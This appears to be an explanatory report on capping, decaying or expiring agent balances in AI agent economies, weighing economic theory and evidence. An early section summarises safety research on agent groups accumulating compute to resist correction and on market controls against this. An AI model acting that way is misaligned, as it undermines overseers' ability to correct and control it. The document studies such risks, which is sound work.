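# What agent economies lose when balances are capped or made to decay

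## Agent economies and the limits placed on what agents hold

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. It may look things up, run code and place orders. An agent economy is a set of linked markets in which AI agents pay one another for work, data, tools or compute (the processor time they run on). Each agent acts for an owner, the person or firm whose money is at stake.

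*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with robots. Robot A needs a job done in a spot where robot B already stands, so A asks B to do it and offers to pay for the time and energy. To check the offer, B pays C, a software agent that gathers information from many robots, for a summary of what else is going on nearby. B then accepts A's request or takes a better one.

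Working agent economies are simpler than proposed ones. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a week-long classifieds market on a private Slack workspace. According to NDTV, agents listed items, haggled and closed deals without human intervention. Each of the 69 participating employees had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adding what their agents had earned from sales and subtracting what they had spent. Other agents already pay for web services through x402, a payment protocol. According to *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), the agent requests a paid resource, the server returns a "Payment Required" code and its terms, the agent signs a transfer, and an intermediary submits the transfer to a blockchain. Payment is usually in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token that its issuer keeps exchangeable for a dollar).

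### The sandbox economy

Dollars and dollar tokens connect agents directly to everyone else's economy, and Tomašev and his co-authors at Google DeepMind worry about that connection. They call a set of linked agent markets a "sandbox economy" and sort such economies by origin and permeability. Origin is whether somebody builds the market deliberately or it grows unplanned as firms deploy agents. Permeability is how much events inside the agent economy and events outside it can affect each other. On the present course, they expect a vast, highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs, far simpler than today's agents, set off a sudden and severe market collapse. In a permeable agent economy, a crash like that could spill over into the human economy.

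Tomašev and colleagues consider a bespoke currency as one partial barrier. Whoever runs the market issues credits and agents pay one another in them, so the high-frequency trade between machines moves credits instead of dollars. The barrier cannot be complete, because agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". An owner might buy credits to secure a compute budget, or sell them to pay for something in the physical world. The researchers would allow such exchange and regulate it, possibly with human oversight at the exchange point.

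They treat permeability as the most important design variable, with the caveat that it is a collective property no single actor controls. An operator can narrow its own exchange window but has no say over the windows other people open.

### Why designers would keep balances small

A companion paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), gives the safety case in more detail. It starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task that humans routinely do) first appears as a "patchwork", a network of specialised agents that delegate to one another, none of them generally capable alone. There would then be no single system to test or switch off, and the rules of the market would become one of the main means of control.

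Those rules are meant to address several dangers. A group of agents could accumulate enough power and compute to outcompete the rest of the market, then use its resources to resist correction. A local failure could cascade. A sudden rise in collective capability could speed up further gains, which the paper calls runaway intelligence. The proposed remedies include circuit breakers that slow or halt trade when transactions spike, strict resource quotas for agents that cross a monitored threshold, and taxes on excessive accumulation. The paper also describes a tradeoff it calls "the leakage problem". The market has economic value only because it affects the real world, but every channel through which it does so is a possible route for harm.

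A cap on credits works like a crude quota. If no account can hold much, no account can buy up a large share of the available compute, and a manipulated agent can lose only a little of its owner's money at once. The total that agents could try to exchange at once in a panic is also smaller. These are inferences from the paper's list of dangers, some of which balance limits address better than others. The limits restrict how much an agent holds at one time, so an agent that may hold only 2,000 credits can still earn and spend 2,000 credits a hundred times in an hour. Flash crashes depend on speed and therefore call for the circuit breakers. Decay may even speed up trade by rewarding earlier spending, whereas the paper also suggests a micro-tax on each interaction between agents to slow trade down.

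Limits on what agents hold can also have motives other than safety. Tomašev and colleagues report a design principle from the literature on community currencies, the local monies that towns and associations issue, that money should circulate fast to prevent hoarding. In their proposed auctions for shared resources, the operator would release new credits at intervals so that allocations follow changing priorities.

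### One account under three rules

An agent that earns 100 credits a day and spends nothing has 6,000 credits after 60 days if its balance is not limited. Balance limits are three kinds of rule that would change that total.

A balance cap is the maximum number of credits that one account may hold. With a cap of 2,000, an account that starts empty and earns 100 credits a day stops growing after 20 days. The operator must then choose whether the ledger rejects the next payment or accepts it and passes the surplus to the operator. Either way, the agent's owner gains nothing from the job.

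Decay, which the literature on money calls demurrage, is a charge that shrinks every balance by a fixed percentage per period. At 5% a day the account follows a simple rule:

balance tomorrow = 0.95 × balance today + 100

The charge starts at 5 credits on the first 100 and grows with the balance. When the balance reaches 2,000, the charge is 100 credits a day, which equals the account's earnings, so the balance stops growing. This savings ceiling is the earnings per period divided by the decay rate. The daily rate here is steep because it was chosen to give the three rules the same maximum. Gitcoin's *Demurrage* (2026), a short explainer from a crypto funding platform, uses 5% a month as its example. *Proof of Return*, a forum proposal for a general currency on Ethereum, combines decay of about 3.17% a day with a base ceiling of 1,000 in a dollar stablecoin.

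With expiry, unspent credits become worthless after a set date. If an account receives 100 credits a day, spends none, and each credit lasts 20 days, the balance climbs to 2,000, and from day 21 the oldest 100 credits expire as each new 100 arrive.

| Rule | Day 10 | Day 20 | Day 60 | Day 40, if earnings stop after day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Cap of 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
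| Decay of 5% a day | 803 | 1,283 | 1,908 | 460 |
| Expiry after 20 days | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

Under each rule, the account has lost roughly 4,000 of the 6,000 credits it earned by day 60. The rules differ in the last column. An agent that has saved up to its cap can hold that balance indefinitely, whereas decay gradually reduces an idle balance and expiry removes it on schedule. An agent that spends each day's earnings the same day is barely affected by any of the three.

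The rules also differ in how easily an owner can get round them. An owner with two accounts can hold twice the cap, so a cap works only if the operator knows which accounts have the same owner. Tomašev and colleagues discuss this as the Sybil problem, in which one actor creates many fake identities to claim more than its share, and in their safety paper they propose tying every agent's cryptographic identity to a verified legal owner. Splitting a balance between accounts doesn't avoid decay or expiry, since a five per cent decay takes the same total from two halves as from the whole.

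Expiry needs more bookkeeping than the other two, because credits in the same account can expire on different dates. *Time-Bucketed Balance Records* (Scovil and Nanjundappa, 2025) presents a token design that handles this, for uses such as prepaid access to software services. An account always spends its oldest valid credits first, and a credit keeps its original expiry date when it changes hands. Without the second rule, each transfer would restart the clock, and two agents could keep their credits from ever expiring by paying each other back and forth. The rule also means that a seller may receive credits with only an hour left, which the ledger counts at full value even though they are worth less to the seller. To save storage, the design rounds expiry dates up, so with a 30-day life and 100 time slots, a credit may last up to 7.2 hours too long.

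A flat daily charge is a cost of living, which is different from decay. In the simulated world of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), every active day and every call to a model uses up a fixed amount of an agent's "energy", and an agent whose energy reaches zero drops out. With a flat charge of 5 credits a day, the account above would grow by 95 a day with no ceiling, and the burden would fall on the poorest agents.

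### Limits on holding and limits on spending

Most of the limits that designers write into agent payment systems govern spending. They do so because, according to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), giving an agent an unconstrained corporate card or private key is unacceptable, so an institution needs evidence of a mandate and a budget behind each payment. *Internet Agent Communication Protocol* (Gebauer, 2026), an individual's draft and not an adopted standard, would have agents attach a "Budget-Limit" to each request, such as 5,000 tokens or 10 dollars, and would let the owner top up the budget when it runs low. Anthropic's $100 budgets also limited spending. They fixed what each participant started with, and an agent that sold well could finish with more.

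A spending limit can make an agent accumulate unspent earnings, and a balance limit penalises it for holding them. An agent subject to both can lose income however well it chooses its purchases. Suppose the agent earning 100 credits a day may spend at most 80. It saves 20 a day whether or not its owner has any use for savings, reaches a 2,000-credit cap after 100 days, and from then on loses a fifth of its income.

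Agents do have reasons to hold a balance. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for an agent currency, treats as central the fact that agents must keep paying for model inference, and that one that cannot pay is in practice offline. A balance is therefore working capital that covers these payments when income is low. ClawCoin aims for a unit whose purchasing power over compute stays stable, which is nearly the opposite of decay.

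Whether a limit is worth having depends on how it affects the value of the trades and projects that the economy makes possible. The number of trades is a partial measure of that value. In an experiment on whether agents could manage by barter alone, described on the aleximas Substack, an agent succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted. But the number of trades, or the total credits changing hands, can rise while the value falls. If an agent with expiring credits pays 50 for a dataset that is worth 30 to the agent's owner and cost the seller 40 to produce, turnover rises by 50 and the buyer's and seller's owners are together 10 worse off. Turnover also leaves out projects that never start because no agent could save enough to pay for them.

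### The state of direct evidence

The published record shows no agent economy running with capped, decaying or expiring balances as of late 2026. *Proof of Return* has both decay and a ceiling, but it is a proposal and does not involve agents. In wal.sh's *Agent Token Exchange*, a mock economy on a personal research site, agents earn tokens and pool them for expensive model calls, but its rate limits are there to stop runaway spending rather than to limit balances.

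Simulations could in principle fill the gap, but so far they are poorly suited to it. Economic studies with language-model agents often involve only two agents under a fixed protocol, according to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026). That setup can show tacit collusion, but it can't represent a large project that needs many suppliers. Large social simulators have up to 100,000 agents, but *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) notes that their prices seldom result from supply and demand. They therefore can't be used to measure how a cap distorts prices.

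The closest evidence on saving comes from *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), which simulated a Nepalese tourist district with 100 agents and used software to account for every rupee. The simulation had no balance limits. In one treatment, 20 agents picked at random received 5,000 rupees each, and about 13 simulated days later they still held 96.7% of the money. The paper estimates that agents spent 3 to 4% of the windfall, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 20 to 50% for human households.

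A designer could take this as an argument for decay, since agents like these would let money pile up. It could equally mean that a cap would do little harm, if the saving served no purpose. The experiment doesn't show which reading is right, and its agents may not be typical, since every outcome Regmi and colleagues measured changed when they swapped the underlying model for another. Prices in the town barely moved, with about 0.3% of menu items ever repriced, partly because of how the simulation set up its menus.

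So the case for and against balance limits has to draw mostly on economic theory and on human institutions with similar rules, such as currencies that charged a fee for holding them, budgets that lapse at the end of the year, and accounts with a ceiling. Some of this evidence applies readily to agents. A balance that loses 5% a day does so whoever holds it, and no single account can hold enough to pay for a project that costs more than the cap. Findings that depend on human impatience, habit or local loyalty may not apply. In the simulated town, agents spent at most a fifth of the share of a windfall that humans spend, which is a reason to expect some of these findings to fail for agents.

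## The view that limits shut out large and long projects

An agent whose balance is capped at 2,000 credits can never buy a dataset that sells for 3,000, even if it earns 100 credits a day for ten years. Economists call such a purchase indivisible, or lumpy, because the buyer gets nothing useful until it has paid in full. If the dataset is worth 20,000 credits to the agent's owner and costs the seller 1,000 to supply, the cap prevents a gain of 19,000 credits, and it would block the purchase however much the dataset was worth.

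The seller's account can't hold 3,000 credits either, so an operator that wants to allow large sales has to exempt both accounts from the cap or let the seller exchange the credits for dollars as they arrive. The agents could also split the price into two payments of 1,500, but then one has to trust the other between payments.

### The savings ceiling

Decay has no such sharp edge, and its cost takes some algebra to see. Let an agent start with nothing, earn *e* credits a day and lose a fraction *d* of its balance each day. After *t* days the first day's earnings have shrunk *t* − 1 times, the second day's *t* − 2 times, and so on up to the latest earnings, which have not shrunk at all. The balance is the sum of these remnants:

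e × [1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)^(t − 1)]

This is a geometric series, and it adds up to

balance after t days = (e/d) × (1 − (1 − d)^t)

As the days pass, (1 − d)^t shrinks towards zero without getting there, so the balance creeps up towards the savings ceiling, e/d, and never passes it. Turning the formula round gives the time an agent needs to save a price *P*:

days needed = ln(1 − P × d/e) / ln(1 − d)

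If *P* is at least e/d, the formula has no solution because it would take the logarithm of zero or a negative number, so no amount of waiting is enough.

With earnings of 100 credits a day and decay of 1% a day, the ceiling is 10,000 credits.

| Price of project | Days to save, no decay | Days to save, 1% a day | Credits earned by then | Share of earnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 23 | 2,300 | 10% |
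| 5,000 | 50 | 69 | 6,900 | 28% |
| 8,000 | 80 | 161 | 16,100 | 50% |
| 9,900 | 99 | 459 | 45,900 | 78% |
| 12,000 | 120 | never | – | – |

The 8,000-credit project takes twice as long as it would without decay, and the agent loses half of what it earns. The agent can save enough for the 9,900-credit project only by earning 45,900 credits. An owner who values the result at 30,000 would pay 9,900 for it but would lose by saving for it under these rules. So decay rules out more projects than the ceiling alone suggests. A cap of 10,000 would also exclude the 12,000-credit project, but it would let the agent buy the 8,000-credit one on day 80 without losing any credits.

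Not all of this is waste, because the operator can reissue the credits that decay removes, which moves purchasing power from savers to others. The agent economy as a whole loses only the 81 days of delay and the projects that owners give up on.

Unlike a cap, which sets the same limit for everyone, decay is also harder on low earners than on high earners. At a daily decay rate of d, an agent can save at most 1/d days of earnings, which is 100 days at 1%. An agent that earns 1,000 credits a day saves 12,000 in 13 days instead of 12, while an agent that earns 100 a day never gets there. This is awkward for a designer who adopts decay to prevent concentration, because it leaves the large projects to the agents that already earn the most.

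Under decay, the ceiling on an agent's balance depends on its earnings after running costs. *ClawCoin* describes an agent's treasury as yesterday's balance plus revenue minus operating cost. An agent with revenue of 500 credits a day and costs of 400 nets 100, so at 1% decay its ceiling is 10,000 credits, only 20 days of revenue. If a modest rise in the price of compute raises its costs by a tenth, to 440, it nets 60 and the ceiling drops to 6,000. The 8,000-credit project, which was slow but possible, is then impossible. Agents that resell other agents' work on thin margins would be the most exposed to this.

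### Rate and horizon

A charge of 1% a day is very steep by the standards of the people who first proposed decaying money. Silvio Gesell, a German merchant and self-taught economist, wanted banknotes to lose value unless the holder regularly stuck stamps on them. Rehme's *Silvio Gesell's Schwundgeld Reconsidered* quotes his American example, in which a $100 note needs a ten-cent stamp every week, or $5.20 a year.

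If balances decay at 5.2% a year, an agent that saves 100 credits a day for a year has about 35,500 of its 36,500 credits left. The loss is 2.6%, half the annual rate, because the average credit has been in the account for only half the year. The 8,000-credit project takes 81 days instead of 80. Savings still have a ceiling, but it is more than 18 years of earnings.

The rates that came up earlier, in Gitcoin's explainer and in the *Proof of Return* proposal, fall on either side of 1% a day:

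| Decay rate | Savings ceiling | Lost after saving for 30 days | Lost after saving for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% a year (Gesell) | 18.7 years of earnings | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 5% a month (Gitcoin's example) | 1.6 years | 2.4% | 26% |
| 1% a day | 100 days | 13% | 73% |
| 3.17% a day (*Proof of Return*) | 32 days | 35% | 91% |

When losses are small, the share of earnings lost is roughly the decay rate times the saving time, divided by two. Only the product of the two matters, so whether a rate is gentle or harsh depends on how long agents need to save. Saving for 161 days at 1% a day costs the same share of earnings as saving for about 30 years at Gesell's rate. An agent that can earn the price of its project in two days loses only half a percent, even at 1% a day. Software that works around the clock may well earn faster than a human saver, and to that extent the comparison with human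 money overstates the damage. But at 1% a day, it would still lose a large share of its earnings on a project that took months to fund.

Some proposals for decaying money include a durable currency for saving, an implicit concession that decaying money alone doesn't suit large or long projects. *Universal Basic Income with Time-Decaying Currency* (2026) models a society in which the government hands out a decaying currency meant strictly for short-term consumption, while employers pay wages in ordinary money. People can save only in ordinary money, and they can't convert the decaying currency into it. An agent economy could likewise use decaying credits for everyday trade and durable ones for projects, but the durable credits would then accumulate in the way balance limits are meant to prevent.

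### McKinnon's argument

Economists disagree about whether a poor return on money is bad for investment. In the neoclassical growth theory that *Financial Liberalisation and Domestic Saving in Economic Development* argues against, lower real returns on financial wealth stimulate saving and investment, because people choose between holding money and machines and buy more machines when money earns a lower return. The economist Martin Menner's model of taxed money also gives the opposite of the result described next.

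Ronald McKinnon argued in *Money and Capital in Economic Development* (1973) that money and physical capital are complementary in poor countries, because people there have to build up money before they can invest. A farmer who wants a well or a tractor can't buy a tenth of one, and no bank will lend to him, so he has to save the whole price first. If his money loses value while he saves, he may never start. *Financial Liberalization Savings and Economic Development in Pakistan* (Khan and Hasan, 1998) states the two assumptions behind this argument, which are that everyone has to finance their own projects and that projects can't be divided into pieces small enough to buy without first accumulating money.

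The hypothesis makes two testable predictions. People should hold more money, adjusted for prices, when the return on physical capital is high, because they are saving to buy some. Investment as a share of national income should also rise with the real return on money, which is the interest rate on deposits minus expected inflation. Decay works like a negative deposit rate, so if McKinnon is right, it should reduce investment.

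An agent in a bounded economy is much like McKinnon's farmer. If nobody lends credits and the owner doesn't top up the account, the agent has to pay for any large, indivisible purchase from its balance, and the formula for the savings ceiling quantifies the same problem the farmer faces. The comparison no longer holds if the agent can borrow, pool purchases with others or get money from its owner.

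### What the tests found

Most tests of McKinnon's hypothesis cover a single country or a small group. Moore (2009), in *A critical appraisal of McKinnon’s complementary hypothesis*, used data on 108 developing countries from 1970 to 2006. She estimated one equation for how much money people hold and another for private investment. She included bank credit in the investment equation because higher deposit rates can also raise investment without self-finance, by leading people to deposit more and banks to lend more.

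Both of McKinnon's predictions had the right sign and were statistically significant, but the deposit rate's effect on investment was small. In Moore's estimate, a rise of ten percentage points in the real deposit rate goes with an investment share about 0.23% higher, which would move it from 20% of national income to roughly 20.05%. A one-point rise in bank credit as a share of national income has about six times the effect of a one-point rise in the deposit rate. When Moore added foreign investment, public spending and trade to the equation, the deposit-rate effect shrank sharply but stayed significant, while the credit effect held up. She calls the influence of the deposit rate "numerically marginal".

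The pattern across countries fits McKinnon's logic better than the average does. The link between deposit rates and investment was stronger in low-income countries and weaker in upper-middle-income ones, and it also weakened as stock markets and banks developed. Moore uses this to explain why Fry (1978) found no support in seven Asian countries and Gupta (1984) found little in 25 Asian and Latin American ones. By then, many of these countries had banks that could lend for large purchases such as a tractor. Tests on poorer countries, or on single countries such as India and Pakistan, had mostly supported McKinnon.

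Moore's small estimate is a poor guide to how decay would affect an agent economy. The median real deposit rate in her data is 0.8%, but the lowest is about −23,750%, from the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1994. A few hyperinflations like that can flatten a straight line fitted to all the data, so the effect in ordinary conditions may be larger than she estimates. People in those countries could also save in cattle, gold or dollars, so a bad return on money need not have stopped them from saving. An agent that could hold only credits would not have those alternatives.

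The estimate is also unreliable at the higher decay rates some designers propose. For Gesell's 5.2% a year, it implies that investment falls by about a tenth of one percent, which is plausible. But a currency that decays by 1% a day loses 97% of its value in a year, and Moore's equation gives conflicting results depending on how that loss is entered. A deposit rate of −97% lowers the investment share by about 2%, while the inflation that would destroy the same purchasing power, around 3,800%, lowers it by more than half.

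The dependence on credit does carry over. The return on money hardly affected investment where people could borrow, but it mattered more where they couldn't. Likewise, the savings ceiling should most limit agents whose only source of funds is their own earnings.

### Which agent projects are large and indivisible

An agent can sometimes pay for a large project in small installments. Suppose a compute run costs 500 credits a day for 16 days, 8,000 in all, and the agent earns 100 a day. If the provider requires full payment in advance, the agent needs 161 days to save 8,000 credits when balances decay by 1% a day. If the provider bills daily and the run can stop and restart, the agent can save for five days, run for one, and repeat. It then finishes on day 80 without ever holding more than 500 credits, so a cap of 2,000 makes no difference. With 1% daily decay, it finishes around day 82.

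An intermediate case is a run that the provider bills daily but that can't stop partway. If the agent spends 400 credits a day more than it earns, it needs 6,400 at the start to cover a 16-day run. Under the 2,000 cap, it runs out after five days and loses the work. Whether a limit binds depends on the largest shortfall the agent must cover at any one time, which can be far below the project's total price.

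Many compute jobs can stop and resume later. Developers routinely save a training run's state at intervals so that they can restart it after a crash. But stopping may not be practical if a provider rents out a large block of machines only for a fixed term, or if a result would be worthless two months late. Most calls to a model or a web service don't raise this problem, since agents already pay for them one request at a time.

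Datasets vary in the same way. The owner of an existing dataset can sell it by the row or by subscription at almost no extra cost, so buyers need a large sum at once only if the seller chooses to charge that way, and tight balance limits would give sellers a reason to change their terms. But if somebody must first collect the data, the collector wants to see the whole fee before starting. An exclusive licence also needs a large payment, because buying part of an exclusive right is no use. Tomašev and colleagues expect research agents to pay other organisations for proprietary tools, simulators and data, and they point out that experiments tend to use a good deal of material and energy. Simulator time is easy to sell by the hour, but a laboratory experiment on living cells has to run to the end once it has started. Balance limits therefore mainly threaten commissions, exclusive rights, reserved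 capacity and physical experiments, which are a small part of what agents buy now but could be a large part of what makes them valuable later.

How soon that matters depends partly on how long a job agents can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes its measure of this, the "time horizon", in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its researchers estimate how long human experts need for each task in a set, then fit a curve for each model that relates task length to the model's chance of success. The usual headline figure is the task length at which that chance is 50%. By May 2026 this figure had reached about sixteen hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. If that pace held, the figure would reach 160 hours, a working month, in a little over 14 months.

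Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the figure covers only software tasks, that a 50% chance of success is a low bar, and that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a sixteen-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. METR's own staff are wary too. The full title of a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

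Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses similar data to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate the length of job an agent can handle in practice, and that the gap is widening. By either account, agents working on their own mostly finish jobs that are hours long, and few agents in 2026 could carry out a project that takes 161 days to fund.

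A longer task also doesn't necessarily involve larger indivisible purchases, because METR's hours measure human labour, not when costs are due. Longer tasks matter for balance limits because an agent that earns its fee on completion has to cover inference and tools until then, and those costs can be substantial. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A contractor agent that ran up costs at the median rate for ten days before its client paid would need $24,000 in hand. A cap below that would rule the job out unless the client paid in stages, even though every purchase could be split into smaller ones.

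The largest of these projects are also the ones that worry safety researchers most, but a cap stops the useful ones along with the dangerous ones. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) instead proposes limiting agents by their performance on robustness tests. Each agent belongs to a tier with its own budget ceiling and may accept only contracts open to that tier or below. Its exposure, the total penalties it would owe if all its current contracts failed, can rise only if its tested robustness rises, and its certification decays unless it retakes the tests. An agent that has earned the right tier can therefore take a big contract, however poor it is, if someone else puts up the money.

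## The view that decay costs little or even helps

The savings ceiling limits an agent that keeps its savings as credits, but Gesell expected savers to stop doing that. If credits decay by 1% a day, an agent that holds 100 of them for 100 days has 37 left, while an agent that lends them out at no interest has 100 when the borrower repays. The loan also lets the borrower start a project that would otherwise have had to wait. If most savers found such borrowers, decay would cost them little and might even raise investment.

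### Gesell's claim about saving

Gesell made the argument in *The Natural Economic Order* (1916), partly through invented characters. In the chapter *How Free-Money Will Be Judged*, an economist who has spent his career explaining why interest must exist watches it fall towards zero under decaying money. He reasons that ordinary money doesn't decay, while most goods rot, rust or cost something to store. Savers can therefore hold back their money until somebody offers interest, while owners of goods can't wait. Nobody builds a house unless the rent will cover that interest as well as the upkeep. Once money decays, savers lose by waiting too. Savings banks can't store deposits without loss, so they lend at 3%, then at 2%, and finally without interest, and builders keep building for lower and lower rents.

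Gesell argues in *Completion of the Free-Money Theory of Interest* that people would save for old age, illness and their children even without interest. A house or ship that pays no interest can store savings for decades, because the part of the rent or freight charge that covers wear returns its cost over its life. He even thought that falling interest would make some people save more, since someone who lives on the interest from 8 units of capital at 5% needs 10 units at 4% to keep the same income. This holds for savers with a fixed income target, but others may respond to a lower return by consuming more.

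Gesell also considered people who would hoard gold or gems instead. He argued that if everyone did so, their prices would soar in good years and collapse when a bad harvest made everyone sell at once. He thought savers would not do it again after that. Keynes doubted that savers would run out of substitutes for money so easily.

Gesell's savers always have something durable to buy or somebody to lend to. Agents have these options only if they can own assets that earn income, such as a robot, a reserved block of compute or a dataset that brings in fees, or if they can lend credits and expect repayment. In a market that sells only services for immediate use, decay can make agents spend more of their savings but can't lead them to invest in capital.

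### Tobin's argument and Stockman's reply

In 1965 James Tobin made the neoclassical argument that inflation leads people to buy more machines because money earns less. Economists call this the Mundell-Tobin effect, after Tobin and Robert Mundell (Rehme 2024, *On 'Rusting' Money*). The return on capital falls as capital becomes more plentiful. Suppose people save 20 units of output a year, adding 3 to their money balances and putting 17 into machines. If decay cuts the 3 to 1, they put 19 into machines.

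This argument treats money and capital as alternative ways to hold wealth. Alan Stockman replied in 1981 that the result reverses if people must hold money before they can buy capital, because anything that makes money costlier to hold then makes machines costlier too. If credits decay by 1% a day, an agent that has to hold them for ten days before buying a 1,000-credit machine must set aside about 1,106. The machine's earnings also arrive as credits, which shrink until the agent can reinvest them. If people need money only for consumption, the effect on capital disappears. McKinnon's argument about farmers who save up for a tractor also assumes that people must hold money before they can invest.

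Whether Stockman's condition holds depends on how the market is designed. Decay taxes investment in this way if the agent has to buy the machines from its own balance, but not if its owner buys them with dollars and the agent uses credits only for running costs.

### Taxing money to make buyers search

Neither Tobin nor Stockman considered the effort it takes to find a trading partner, but a separate line of theory starts from it. Li (1995), in *The Optimal Taxation of Fiat Money in Search Equilibrium*, studied an economy in which buyers with money choose how hard to look for sellers. Each buyer weighs the effort of looking against its own gain from a trade and ignores the seller's gain, so buyers as a group may look too little.

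Suppose one more query costs a buyer 1.2 credits and raises its chance of a trade by ten percentage points. The trade would leave the buyer 10 credits better off and the seller 6 better off. The buyer's expected gain from the query is only 1 credit, so it doesn't make the query, even though the expected gain to buyer and seller together is 1.6. Now suppose the buyer will lose 3 credits to decay if it still holds its money at the end of the day. Trading also avoids that loss, so the buyer's expected gain rises to 1.3 credits and it makes the query.

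In Li's model, each trader holds either one unit of money or one unit of goods, and government agents tax money by confiscating it from holders at random. The conclusion holds only if the economy is productive enough, because otherwise additional trades aren't worth the effort of finding them. In *The Efficiency of Monetary Exchange in Search Equilibrium*, Li (1997) again argued that traders choose their effort based on their private gain and that the outcome is inefficient.

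### Menner's economy

A model in which everyone holds one unit of something is of little use for studying investment. Menner (2011), in *"Gesell" Tax and Efficiency of Monetary Exchange*, puts the search argument into a model with firms, jobs, inventories and capital. Each of the many households makes one good that it can neither consume nor use as its own capital, so it has to trade. Some members of a household enjoy leisure, while others look for jobs, work for other households' firms, run the household's own firms, or act as buyers.

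The household gives every buyer the same amount of money. When a buyer finds a seller of the right good, the two bargain over the terms with equal power, and the buyer brings the goods home. The household consumes some and adds the rest to its capital. Buyers who find no such seller suffer no personal loss, because the household shares everything. Firms keep unsold goods as inventories, which slowly deteriorate.

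At the end of each period the government takes a fixed fraction of whatever money the household has left after sales, purchases and wages. The revenue helps to pay for public spending. Households choose how hard their buyers search by balancing the two sides of this condition:

cost of a little more search = chance of a trade it brings × (value of the goods − (1 − tax rate) × value of the money paid)

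The tax rate appears on the right because money the buyer keeps would lose that fraction anyway, so the buyer gives up less by spending it. If the goods are worth 110 to the buyer and the price is 100, the buyer gains 10 without a tax. With a tax of 1.25% a quarter, or about 5% a year, the buyer gains 11.25, so the tax raises the reward for searching by an eighth. Prices also adjust in the full model, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

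More search means more trades and fewer goods deteriorating in storage, which leaves more to consume and invest. But the tax also makes households hold less purchasing power in money, so each trade is smaller. The gain from additional trades outweighs the loss from smaller ones only at low tax rates. Menner solved the model for inflation between about −2% and 7% a year and tax rates from zero to 9% a year. Capital, output, consumption and investment all peak at moderate combinations of inflation and tax. With zero inflation, the best tax is around 5% a year, close to the 5.2% in Gesell's banknote example. Capital rises even though buyers must pay for it in money, as in Stockman's model, because the additional trades outweigh the cost of holding the money.

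### The Friedman rule

Decay contradicts the best-known theory of how much money should return to its holder. Money costs almost nothing to create, so Milton Friedman argued that people shouldn't have to economise on it. They economise when a safe bond pays more than money, and the nominal interest rate measures that gap. Friedman's rule is to bring the rate to zero. A central bank can do this by shrinking the money supply at the rate people discount the future, so that falling prices give money the same real return as a safe bond. In Menner's model, prices then fall by about 2% a year.

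In that model the Friedman rule fails without a tax. At a zero interest rate a buyer is as well off keeping money as spending it, so no buyer looks for a seller, and trade for money stops. Buyers search only if the interest rate is higher than minus the tax rate, so with a positive tax they search even at zero. Menner puts the best tax under the rule at 5 to 6% a year in his introduction but at 4 to 6% in his discussion of the results.

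Even economists who model search have not settled whether the Friedman rule is best. Hiraguchi and Kobayashi (2013), in *On the optimality of the Friedman Rule in a New Monetarist Model*, also found that buyers search too little under the rule, but in a market where everyone takes prices as given. They contrast this with earlier work by Lagos and Rocheteau, in which buyers and sellers bargain or sellers post prices, and the rule is best. Menner's traders bargain too, so the way prices form can't be the whole explanation. An agent market could set prices in any of these ways. Agents haggled in Anthropic's classifieds experiment, while a web service that charges through x402 posts its price.

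### The start of the tax, and the measure of welfare

The gains in Menner's model arrive late. When the government introduces a permanent tax in normal times, search effort rises by about 20% and firms' inventories eventually fall by about 30%. Output and employment drop while firms run down their stocks, because they need to produce less. Output later recovers to a higher level than before, but employment stays lower because the economy uses more capital and fewer workers. A 6% tax works better in a simulated recession. Output returns to normal about two quarters later than under a large public spending programme, but it avoids the second slump that follows when the spending ends. The section with these simulations is marked "To be revised", so they are weaker evidence than the long-run results.

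Much of the welfare gain comes from people working less, because fewer goods go to waste in storage. If people care little or nothing about public spending, welfare keeps rising with the tax over the whole range that Menner examined. He considers this implausible, so he gives public spending a substantial weight, which makes welfare peak at a moderate rate. His finding that a moderate rate is best for welfare therefore depends partly on a weight he chose to get a believable answer.

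Menner's households also never have to build up a large balance alone, as the agent saving for a 12,000-credit project does, because they pool all their risk and buy capital a little at a time through many buyers. Buyers must pay with money in every trade and have no second currency. Menner warns that the results may be specific to his model. He suggests testing them with banks, other currencies and barter, and asks how high the tax could go before people gave up money altogether.

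### Rehme and Anwar

Rehme's two-part paper uses a simpler economy without search. Households value consumption, the convenience of money and the possession of real capital, which Rehme calls "love of wealth". He first looks at the short run, with the capital stock, inflation and the money supply held fixed, and finds that all four claims he attributes to Gesell hold. Money circulates faster, and decay combined with new money raises demand and employment. Welfare rises, and workers gain more than owners of capital. Rehme checks the model against data from India's sudden withdrawal of its 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up 86.9% of the currency by value. The withdrawal cut the amount of money, so it is only indirect evidence about decay.

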